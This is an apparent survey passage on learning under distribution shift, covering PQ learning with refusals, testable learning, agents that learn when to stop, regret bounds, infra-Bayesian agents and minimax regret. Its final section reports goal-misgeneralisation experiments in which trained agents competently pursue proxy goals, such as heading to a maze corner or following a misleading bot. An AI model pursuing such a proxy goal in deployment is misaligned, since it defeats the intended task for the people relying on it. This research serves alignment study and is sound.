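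Suppose each hypothesis classifies a papaya as tasty if its softness is below some threshold. On the island, the softest tasty papaya the newcomer finds has a softness of 0.40, and the firmest bad one has a softness of 0.60. ERM picks a threshold of 0.50. The shop has 100 papayas, of which three have a softness between 0.40 and 0.50 and 30 between 0.50 and 0.60. Let $\varepsilon$ be 5%.

In the first round, a threshold of 0.60 also fits the island's papayas but disagrees with $h$ on 30 of the shop's, so Rejectron refuses everything from 0.50 to 0.60. In the second round, the threshold that fits the island's papayas and disagrees most with $h$ on the shop's remaining ones is just above 0.40. It disagrees on only three, which is below the limit of five, so the algorithm stops. Rejectron answers for 70 papayas and is wrong about at most three of them.

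For a class of VC dimension $d$ and $n$ examples from each distribution, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error term is at most $2\varepsilon^*$ and the refusal term at most $\varepsilon^*$, where

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

Thresholds have VC dimension $d=1$. With a million examples from each distribution and $\delta=0.05$, the classifier gives wrong answers on at most 2.2% of deployment inputs and refuses at most 1.1% of inputs from $P$. These rates shrink roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, whereas the error of ordinary learning without a shift shrinks as about $d/n$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no PQ learner can improve on the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate in general.

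Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that the simpler rule of refusing every input whose label the training data do not determine can mean refusing everything, even when $P$ and $Q$ are the same. Suppose papayas are tasty only within some interval of softness, and every papaya the newcomer tried was bad. For any new softness, a sufficiently narrow interval contains it but none of the papayas tried, so the data never determine its label. Rejectron refuses such an interval only if more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the deployment sample falls inside it.

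Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters and tested them on two collections, each half made up of ordinary letters. The rest of the first collection was capitals. The rest of the second was thousands of nearly invisible variations on a few letters that a classifier had got wrong. The simplified method trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs, and refuses those that clearly look like deployment. With a suitable cut-off, it made few errors on both collections and rarely refused ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides what to refuse without seeing deployment inputs, handled the capitals very well but misclassified all of the variations.

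### When the classifier refuses almost everything

A PQ learner can meet its guarantee and still refuse nearly every deployment input. The only general limit is

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[x\notin G]\;\le\;\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin G]+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of inputs. If the two distributions have no inputs in common, the distance is 1 and the limit is empty. The guarantee is stronger where they overlap. If the classifier refuses 1% of inputs from $P$, then refused inputs that are at most ten times as common in deployment as in training make up at most 10% of deployment.

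The start-up with the blood test shows how this could happen. Suppose its classifier had learned to classify people by age. A rule based on a real sign of the disease would agree with it about the students and the elderly patients, but not about healthy older men. If the class contained both rules, Rejectron would refuse to classify healthy older men, which is much better than telling them they are sick. But most of the men who take the test would be healthy, so the test would seldom give a result.

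The hypothesis class also affects which inputs Rejectron refuses. If the class contains both "cat" and "cat XOR yellow pixel", Rejectron will refuse every photograph with a yellow pixel. If the developer leaves out all rules that use the pixel, Rejectron may answer on all of those photographs. It does not favour simple rules, so a far-fetched alternative in the class counts as much as a plausible one. The developer's choice of class therefore acts as a prior, and the guarantee fails if the true rule is outside the class.

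The guarantee assumes a fixed labelling rule, which excludes concept shift, and it requires a sample of deployment inputs, so it does not cover systems that must answer before anyone has collected one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that refusals can still be useful afterwards, for example if a site reruns its image filter every day and sends the refused images to a person. They also warn that a classifier may refuse some groups of people more often than others, and that developers might use refusals as an excuse not to collect representative data.

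Kalai and Kanade instead set a fixed price $\alpha$ for each refusal, with a wrong answer costing 1. Their method considers every rule in the class that fits the training data, and chooses its refusals to minimise the total cost under whichever of these rules would be worst. The expected cost per deployment input is then at most

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)+\frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n}$$

If each refusal incurs a loss of 0.1, the distance is 0.3, $d$ is 1 and $n$ is 10,000, this comes to 0.033. Even with no overlap, the loss is barely more than the 0.1 from refusing everything. The second term also shrinks at the faster rate of ordinary learning, because the method does not have to limit refusals on $P$ separately. This seems the more useful guarantee when someone can assign a loss to a refusal.

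### Accepting or rejecting a whole deployment set

Rejectron relies on exact ERM, which is computationally infeasible in the worst case even for some very simple classes. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) looked for faster algorithms by using a coarser decision, in which the learner either rejects the entire deployment set or accepts it and supplies a classifier. With high probability, the learner must accept if $P$ and $Q$ are the same, and if it accepts, the classifier's deployment risk must be at most $\varepsilon$.

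One test measures how much of the deployment set falls where the training data do not determine the label. In the papaya shop, 33 of the 100 papayas lie in the gap between 0.40 and 0.60, so with a limit of 5% the learner would reject the whole shop, whereas Rejectron answers for 70 papayas. Another test compares averages of the features and of their products in the two samples, and rejects the deployment set if any differ noticeably. This test can reject harmless shifts. If the island's papayas are spread evenly over all levels of softness and the shop stocks only the softer half, the averages differ, although the island's data cover everything in the shop.

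These tests lead to efficient algorithms for several classes, including *halfspaces* (rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary), if the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution such as a bell curve. But some of the tests can reject a deployment set because of a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives versions that accept small shifts, and the first efficient PQ learners for such training distributions. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) makes PQ learning much faster for further classes. Its method repeatedly finds a region that is far more common in deployment than in training and refuses the inputs in it.

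Certifying a classifier for new data can be much harder than learning it. For convex sets in $d$ dimensions, known algorithms for ordinary learning on Gaussian data take roughly $2^{\sqrt d}$ time, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any testable learner needs about $2^{d}$. When $d$ is 100, ordinary learning takes about a thousand steps and testable learning about $10^{30}$, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

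A PQ learner becomes a testable one simply by rejecting any deployment set in which it refuses too many inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (May 2026) that a testable learner can also be turned into a PQ learner if it works for every training distribution.

The construction first runs the testable learner. If the learner accepts, its classifier can label every input without abstaining. If it rejects, it has detected a difference between the training and deployment samples, which can help to tell individual inputs apart. The learner would probably accept a set of $m$ training inputs. If these are replaced one at a time with deployment inputs until it would probably reject, at least one replacement must lower the probability of acceptance by order $1/m$. That step provides a weak test of whether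 a single input came from training or deployment.

Combining many such tests divides the inputs into regions. The new learner refuses in regions where nearly all inputs come from deployment, so it refuses few inputs from $P$. It can give any answer in regions where nearly all inputs come from training, because few deployment inputs fall there. The testable learner accepts in the remaining regions, so its classifier is reliable there.

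Because of this equivalence, known difficulties with PQ learning also apply to testable learning. Without assumptions about the training distribution, both are at least as hard for halfspaces as some famous problems in learning theory that had no known efficient algorithm when the paper appeared. Klivans and colleagues avoid this obstacle for halfspaces by letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the deployment data. This is realistic only if someone can label artificial inputs.

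### When no rule in the class is perfect

The guarantees above assume that some rule in the class makes no errors. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class is wrong 2% of the time in both training and deployment, no PQ learner can guarantee that its error rate and refusal rate are both below 5%.

The usual standard for testable learning allows a deployment risk of $\lambda+\mathrm{opt}+\varepsilon$, where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest training risk in the class and $\lambda$ is the best joint error. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that this standard is weak even when the training and deployment distributions are the same. If the best rule is wrong 5% of the time, $\lambda$ counts that error twice and $\mathrm{opt}$ counts it once, so the standard allows a risk of 15% plus $\varepsilon$.

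Stavropoulos proposes a replacement, the *shift multiaccuracy error*:

$$\mathrm{SMAE}(h)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big(\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq f(x)]-\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[y\neq f(x)]\Big)$$

Here $f$ ranges over the rules in the class $\mathcal F$. If this error is at most 1% and a rule is wrong on 5% of training cases, then $h$ disagrees with that rule on at most 6% of deployment inputs. A learner can estimate both probabilities without deployment labels.

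Applied to the rule with the best joint error, this limit on disagreement gives a bound on deployment risk, by the same argument as Ben-David and colleagues' bound:

$$R_Q(h)\le \lambda+\mathrm{SMAE}(h)$$

The separate $\mathrm{opt}$ term has disappeared. In the example without a shift, the limit falls from 15% to about 10%, and a further conversion can bring the error close to the 5% of ordinary learning. But nobody can measure $\lambda$ without deployment labels, so the developer must still assume that one rule works reasonably well in both training and deployment.

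The stricter standard includes ordinary learning with imperfect rules as a special case, so the known lower bounds on running time for that problem also apply to it. For halfspaces in $d$ dimensions with normally distributed training inputs, a broad family of algorithms needs time of at least about $d^{1/\varepsilon}$, up to a constant in the exponent.

### Agents that learn when to stop

An agent has to stop before a mistake leads it into trouble. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended PQ learning to agents that imitate an expert. The agent receives recordings of the expert's states and actions in a training environment, but only of the expert's states in the deployment environment. For example, dashcam footage from another city shows where good drivers went but not how they moved the steering wheel. The two environments have the same states, actions and costs, but their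 transition probabilities may differ in any way.

The agent must learn a policy and a rule for when to stop. In the training environment, it should stop early in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes. In the deployment environment, its expected cost up to the stopping point should exceed the expert's by at most $\varepsilon$.

Applying Rejectron separately at every step would satisfy both conditions, but the small chances of failure add up over an episode. For episodes of $H$ steps, this approach needs about $H^2$ times as many recordings as *SeqRejectron*, the method of Goel and colleagues, so about 10,000 times as many for 100 steps. SeqRejectron first finds the policies in its class that match every recorded action of the expert. It follows one of them and uses a few others as *validators*, stopping as soon as any validator would choose a different action.

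The validators need to disagree with the agent no later than the expert would, but the algorithm doesn't know which policy is the expert's. Suppose we draw 19 validators and one challenger at random from the same distribution over policies. By symmetry, the challenger is strictly the first of the 20 to disagree with the agent at most 5% of the time. A standard result from game theory then gives a way to draw validators that works against every policy that fits the recordings, including the expert's. The number of validators does not depend on the length of the episode.

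For policies without randomness, with $n$ recordings from each environment and a class $\Pi$ of possible policies, both the stopping rate in training and the extra cost in deployment shrink as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, if we scale costs so that an episode costs at most 1. The length of the episode matters only if it increases the total cost or the number of possible policies. Experts who act partly at random require more data, because the validators have to add up small disagreements over many steps.

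The agent may still stop immediately in every deployment episode. The cost comparison ends when it stops, so it would not count any later harm to passengers whose car had stopped on a motorway. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which the expert takes over when the agent stops, and they bound the cost of the whole episode. This bound rules out an agent that usually hands over control when it is too late to recover. But the guarantee requires an expert who is ready to take over and recordings of expert behaviour in the new environment. Developers will not have those recordings for an environment they did not foresee.

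An experiment tested the version with handover on LunarLander, a simple simulation of landing a spacecraft. The training environment had no wind, and the deployment environment had a steady wind and a stronger initial push. In each of 20 trials, the agent learned from 30 recordings with actions and 30 without. Its three validators were chosen with a heuristic instead of the procedure in the theorem. With a suitable limit on total disagreement, the agent almost never handed over control in still air but often did in the wind, which improved landing performance. Raising the limit made handovers in the wind rarer, and performance fell towards that of an agent that never hands over.

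## Regret and worst-case guarantees that need no single prior

An agent that hands over control needs a reliable expert. *Prediction with expert advice* is a way of learning from several experts without knowing whether any of them is reliable. Its guarantee holds for every sequence of events, so it needs no prior over environments and no assumption that the future resembles the past.

### Learning from several forecasters

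In each round, $K$ experts each predict a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of rain. An expert can be a person, a program or a fixed rule. The learner combines the experts' predictions into its own. The learner and the experts then see the outcome, and each incurs a loss between 0 and 1, such as the distance between its prediction and the outcome. The learner's *regret* is its total loss over all rounds minus that of the expert with the lowest total loss.

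A learner that copies whichever expert is ahead can be wrong in every round, even if one of the experts is right at least half the time. This happens when two experts always disagree and the one the learner copies is always wrong.

The standard method never commits to one expert:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Predict the weighted average of the experts' predictions.
3. When the outcome arrives, multiply each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is that expert's loss in this round and $\eta$ is a fixed learning rate. Return to step 2.

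To bound the regret, we track the total weight, which starts at $K$. If the best expert's total loss after $T$ rounds is $L^*$, its weight alone is $e^{-\eta L^*}$, so the total is at least that. But whenever the learner incurs a loss of $\ell$, the total weight falls to at most $e^{-\eta\ell+\eta^2/8}$ times its previous value. (This step requires that the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses.) If the learner's total loss is $L$, it follows that $e^{-\eta L^*}\le K e^{-\eta L+\eta^2T/8}$. Taking logarithms and choosing the best $\eta$ gives

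$$L-L^*\;\le\;\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}\;=\;\sqrt{\frac{T\ln K}{2}}\qquad\text{for }\eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln K}{T}}$$

With 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, the learner's total loss is at most about 34 units more than the best expert's. The learning rate is 0.136, so an expert 20 units behind the leader has about one fifteenth of the leader's weight. A million experts would raise the bound only to 83 units. With 10 experts and 100,000 rounds, the bound is 339 units, or about 0.0034 units per round.

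Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* relates this method to Bayesian prediction. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome and $\eta$ is 1, the update is Bayes' rule, and the regret never exceeds $\ln K$ (2.3 nats for ten experts). The universal mixture had the same kind of bound. Using equal starting weights, which look like a prior, doesn't require believing that the experts are equally likely to be right.

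All these bounds are relative to the experts' losses. If each of the ten experts loses 500 units in 1,000 rounds, the learner may lose 534, which is worse than always answering one half. This can happen even when a combination of the experts would do well. Suppose one expert is perfect for 500 rounds and always wrong after a distribution shift, while another is the reverse. Each loses 500 units, although switching between them at the shift would have lost none. A designer who foresees this can add every strategy that switches once between two experts. These 89,910 additional strategies raise the bound on regret to about 76 units, but regret is now measured against a set that includes the perfect switcher.

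Like the universal mixture, the learner must also see the outcome of every round.

### Meta-induction as an answer to Hume

In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz (2023) defends an answer to Hume that relies on these bounds. The idea goes back to Hans Reichenbach, who conceded in the 1930s that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but argued that it will succeed if any method does. His inductive method was to predict that an observed frequency will persist. As Sterkenburg explains, the argument fails because a different method can perfectly predict some sequences that have no stable frequency.

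Schurz applies induction to prediction methods instead of events. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (Bakshi, 2025) distinguishes an a priori and an a posteriori step in this argument. The a priori step is a theorem: a learner that weights methods by their past success will do almost as well as the best of them in the long run, whatever happens. The theorem does not require nature to be uniform. If a fortune-teller really could see the future, the learner would come to follow the fortune-teller. The a posteriori step is the observation that scientific methods have so far predicted better than their rivals, so the learner should favour them.

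Sterkenburg thinks the argument largely succeeds, with qualifications. It depends on a very strong empirical claim about the success of science, and it justifies following science only "for now", since the learner would switch if another method took the lead.

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, raises three objections:

- The no-free-lunch theorems also apply to ways of combining experts, whether we average over sequences or over priors.
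- The guarantee compares methods within each sequence, which Wolpert calls a "head-to-head" comparison. Standard Bayesian decision theory looks only at each method's own expected loss, so it gives no reason to prefer a method for winning such comparisons.
- Under some priors, choosing the method with the worst record beats random guessing, while choosing the one with the best record does worse than guessing. It is therefore false that induction succeeds whenever any method does.

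Like Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Schurz replies that averaging over priors only brings back the uniform distribution. In the long run, that distribution gives zero probability to the sequences in which meta-induction beats inferior methods. There are uncountably many such sequences, and they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction can succeed. The theorem covers only methods whose predictions the learner can see. If the perverse method that trusts bad records is among the experts, the learner will eventually do as well as that method.

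The two theorems are compatible. Suppose 1,000 outcomes are fair coin tosses and ten experts make unrelated guesses. Every method averages 500 errors. The luckiest expert will make about 476, so a learner with 500 errors has a regret of about 24, within the limit of 34. The learner predicts no better than chance, but its regret is low because the best expert does only slightly better.

Schurz seems right about the uniform average and the perverse method, and Wolpert seems right that a head-to-head guarantee doesn't make success any more probable. Meta-induction gives someone with no prior a reason to follow the available method with the best record, but no reason to expect that record to continue. Wolpert adds that scientists compare only a few theories and rarely switch between them, so the guarantee offers little support for science as practised.

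### When the forecaster becomes an agent

An agent usually sees only the reward of the action it took, which makes learning slower. In a bandit problem with $K$ actions, or "arms", whose rewards may vary in any way from round to round, the best achievable regret over $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt{KT}$, instead of $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for $K$ experts. Ignoring constants, this makes regret about 2 times larger with ten arms and about 270 times larger with a million.

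The comparison with the best arm in hindsight is also weaker than it sounds. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, points out that it covers only what another arm would have earned in each round as that round actually occurred. For example, if a navigation system directs thousands of drivers, a side road might have been quick every day but would have filled up if the system had always recommended it.

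One alternative is to compare the agent's reward with the reward that a well-informed agent could *guarantee*. This requires a way to describe environments that are only partly predictable.

### Beliefs as sets of probabilities

A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of probability distributions ("convex" means that it contains every mixture of its members). It represents a belief too vague for a single distribution. A common decision rule chooses the action whose expected reward is highest under the least favourable member of the set. For a credal set $\kappa$ and reward $r$,

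$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\min_{\nu\in\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[\,r(a)\,]$$

Kosoy illustrates the rule with the *Ellsberg paradox*. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A bettor picks an urn and a colour, and wins \$100 if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. People usually value bets on red and black equally within each urn, but will pay less for either bet on the urn with the unknown mixture.

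No prior can explain this. If the probability of red is $q$, a bet on red is worth $100q$ dollars and a bet on black $100(1-q)$, so the two must add up to \$100 for each urn. A credal set in which the probability of red in the unknown urn lies anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 can explain it, because the worst-case probability of winning is 0.4 for either bet. Each bet is then worth \$40, compared with \$50 for the known urn.

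Choosing at random can help under this rule, although it never helps a Bayesian. Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose a colour to bet on wins with probability one half, whatever the urn contains, so this combined bet is worth \$50.

The result depends on how wide the set is. If the probability of red could be anything from 0 to 1, the rule assigns each single bet a value of zero.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

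Bayesian guarantees usually assume *realisability*, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) consider this assumption unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because the world is far more complex than the agent and any exact description of it would be too large to use.

Other agents make this problem worse. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may have to lie outside it. So if Alice uses a strategy inside the class, Bob may need one outside it to learn well against her, which would make her assumption about him false.

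A hypothesis based on credal sets can be true without being complete. For each action, it gives a set of possible distributions over outcomes, and it is true as long as the actual distribution stays within that set, even if the distribution changes from round to round or in response to the agent. For example, a household robot that can't predict what people will do next can still assign probabilities to how a cup will slide and leave people's behaviour open.

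In Kosoy's main example, an algorithm sets a city's traffic lights. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but how many go to the beach and how many to the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. The agent doesn't know the total but can learn it. It doesn't try to predict the split, and looks for light settings that keep waiting times low even under the worst one. If $H(x)$ is the true hypothesis's set of distributions for arm $x$, the agent's regret over $N$ rounds is

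$$N\,\max_{x}\min_{\zeta\in H(x)}\mathbb{E}_\zeta[r]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N}r_n\Big]$$

with the environment behaving as unfavourably as $H$ allows. This compares the agent with someone who knew the true total from the start but not the daily split.

Kosoy's algorithm starts with all its hypotheses and picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It repeats that hypothesis's best action until the average outcome narrows down the possibilities, discards hypotheses that no longer fit, and picks again. For hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, its regret over $N$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt N$, so the shortfall per round tends to zero. The bound depends on this structure, and Kosoy notes that simple hypotheses that only set a minimum on an arm's expected reward often lead to poor bounds.

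Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to reinforcement learning, where the agent passes through several states in each episode. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they reduce the growth of regret over $T$ episodes from about $T^{2/3}$ to about $\sqrt T$. Over a million episodes, regret falls from about 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem.

Their algorithm resembles prediction with expert advice. Each hypothesis is a bettor in an imaginary prediction market and bets whenever the market's forecast conflicts with it. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the forecasts kept violating a true hypothesis, it would profit steadily until it owned more than the total wealth, which is impossible. This limits the total error, measured in squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how far apart two distributions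 are). With 1,000 hypotheses and a 5% chance of failure, the limit is $\ln(2\times1{,}000/0.05)$, or about 10.6, over any number of rounds. An extra bettor profits if the forecasts overestimate rewards.

Several hypotheses can be true at once. If one true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of 0.4 and another guarantees 0.7, an agent with low regret against both will average at least about 0.7. An agent that reasons about the worst case can therefore still use regularities it can describe. This assumes that at least one of its hypotheses is true, which is a weaker assumption than realisability.

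### The cost of computation

Appel and Kosoy's bounds do not limit how long the algorithm takes to compute each choice. Kosoy and Pathak found a linear case where an agent can achieve regret of about $\sqrt T$ in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and the number of rounds. In this case, the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball, such as a disc in two dimensions.

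An early version of their algorithm repeated each action for a fixed number of rounds, and its regret grew as $T^{2/3}$. The AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to $\sqrt T$. The improved algorithm checks the outcomes after every round and moves on as soon as they conflict strongly enough with what it has learned.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P equals NP. Two such changes are replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list, and giving the set of actions flat faces. In these cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis cannot efficiently find its best action. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding the best action is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. A good regret bound therefore does not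 imply that a practical agent can achieve it.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Appel have developed since 2020, adds a way to update worst-case beliefs without abandoning earlier plans. Suppose environments A and B are both possible, and in each a light turns green half the time and red otherwise. If the light turns red, the agent receives 10 in A and 0 in B. If it turns green, the agent can press a left button, which gives 0 in A and 6 in B, or a right button, which gives 4 in both.

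Before seeing the light, the agent should plan to press left on green, because that plan has an expected value of 5 in A and 3 in B, for a worst case of 3, while planning to press right gives 7 in A and 2 in B, for a worst case of 2. But once the light is green, an agent that considers only the remaining payoffs has a worst case of 0 for left and 4 for right, so it switches to right. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the value of the outcomes that the observation ruled out, 5 for A and 0 for B, and adds it to each environment's future value, so the agent still prefers left.

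In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agents of this kind, for small problems without changing states. In one experiment, an unknown process reset the payout probabilities of two arms at every step, keeping the first between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It did better in the worst case than Bayesian agents whose priors put all their weight on a single extreme case. This is weak evidence against Bayesian methods because a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also choose the second arm, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge.

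Their "trap bandit" is a better test. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a 1,000-point loss, while a safe world has no such risk. The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of that arm. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was the 0.7 arm, but none to whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the action with the highest expected reward.

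| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent matched the Bayesian agent with the right prior and did far better than the one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on a randomly drawn belief, reduced the badly informed Bayesian's median regret only to 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, however, the infra-Bayesian agent had a regret of 39.6, which corresponds to choosing the worse arm in 99 of 100 pulls.

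Whether this much caution is sensible depends on how likely a risky world is. The higher-reward arm yields 0.4 more per pull than the other arm in a safe world and 9.6 less in a risky one, so it is better on average if fewer than 4% of worlds are risky. A designer who was confident that at most 2% of worlds are risky could build that limit into the credal set. The same decision rule would then choose the higher-reward arm, because its worst-case expected reward would be 0.5 per pull, compared with 0.3 for the other arm. But someone would have to justify the 2% limit, and the guarantee would no longer apply if the set were wrong. Credal sets let a designer avoid claiming more precision than the evidence supports, but they still require a judgement about what is possible.

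Aryal and colleagues also tested environments that respond to the agent's policy, using Newcomb's problem. The agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing \$1. A predictor puts \$10 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. Taking only the closed box is better on average if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly at each accuracy tested. The agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this tested its decision rule and not its ability to learn.

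### Minimax regret over environments

Worst-case reward gives no guidance if no policy can succeed in one of the possible environments. Suppose a robot earns 1 for finding the exit of a maze, and one of the possible mazes has no exit. A policy that finds the exit 80% of the time in every solvable maze still has a worst-case reward of zero, the same as standing still. If searching is penalised at all, standing still has the higher worst-case reward.

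*Minimax regret* compares each policy with what was achievable in the same environment. If $J_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\theta$, the rule chooses

$$\pi^*=\arg\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\theta}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}J_\theta(\pi')-J_\theta(\pi)\Big]$$

If searching carries no penalty and the best policy always finds the exit in a solvable maze, standing still has a regret of 1 in that maze and searching has a regret of 0.2. Both have zero regret in the maze without an exit, so the rule selects searching.

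Minimax regret can still be very cautious when one mistake is far worse than another. In the trap bandit, always pulling the higher-reward arm has a regret of 960 in a risky world, while always pulling the other arm has a regret of 40 in a safe one. Between these two policies, minimax regret also picks the lower-reward arm.

In 2020 Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues turned minimax regret into a training method called PAIRED. Nobody knows the best possible return in every maze, so they estimate it with a second agent. Training involves three players:

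- The *protagonist* is the agent that the developer wants to train. It tries to maximise its own return.
- The *antagonist* is another agent in the same environments, which also tries to earn a high return.
- The *adversary* designs the environments, for example by placing walls in a maze. It tries to maximise the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's.

An adversary rewarded only for the protagonist's failures could build mazes with no exit, from which the protagonist would learn nothing. In PAIRED, the adversary gets no reward for such a maze, because the antagonist fails too, and none for a maze that both agents solve easily. It gets the most reward for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot yet. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to find new weaknesses, so the mazes tend to become harder at a pace the protagonist can follow. Dennis and colleagues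 found that agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random mazes or against an adversary that only tried to make them fail.

They also proved that if the three players reach an equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its strategy alone, the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy. But training may not reach an equilibrium. If the protagonist and antagonist are both weak in some kind of maze, the difference between their returns will be small there, so the adversary will get little reward for building such mazes.

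The adversary can only search the space of environments that the designer supplied. If it can move the exit, it will put it where a protagonist that always heads for the top right corner does badly. If the designer fixed the exit in that corner, the adversary cannot expose the habit, however long training lasts. An adversary that can only place walls will never produce a slippery floor or reversed controls. The designer therefore still has to decide which environments are possible, even without assigning them probabilities.

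## Which goal an agent carries into deployment

If the exit of a maze is in the top right corner throughout training, an agent earns the same reward whether it learns to find the exit or to go to that corner. An agent that learned to go to the corner may still be very good at getting there when the exit is moved. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

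### Skill without the intended goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental examples, using modified Procgen games. In one, a mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner of its maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. In another, an agent had to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the coin was in a random place, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

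The training levels had many different layouts, which made the agents skilful, but the coin was always at the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The mouse was harder to correct. It still relied on location when the cheese could appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, and stopped only when the region was quite large.

A *proxy goal* leads to much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, but not in deployment. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that can be achieved more often. In one of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before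 opening the remaining chests, even though collecting the extra keys only delayed its reward.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, compared this kind of failure with a loss of skill. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it competently past every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them. An agent that did nothing would have scored about zero, so the agent's skill made the outcome worse.

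"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals" defines goals by behaviour alone. An agent has a goal if its behaviour in some setting amounts to doing a task well, whether or not anything inside it represents that task. The definition also covers systems trained without rewards. In one experiment, the large language model Gopher was given ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before computing an answer. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked, "What's 6?" Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

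### When a good average permits the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when a training objective allows this failure. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one, as in a maze with the cheese in the corner. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than an amount $C$ short of the best possible return under the intended goal, as in most mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

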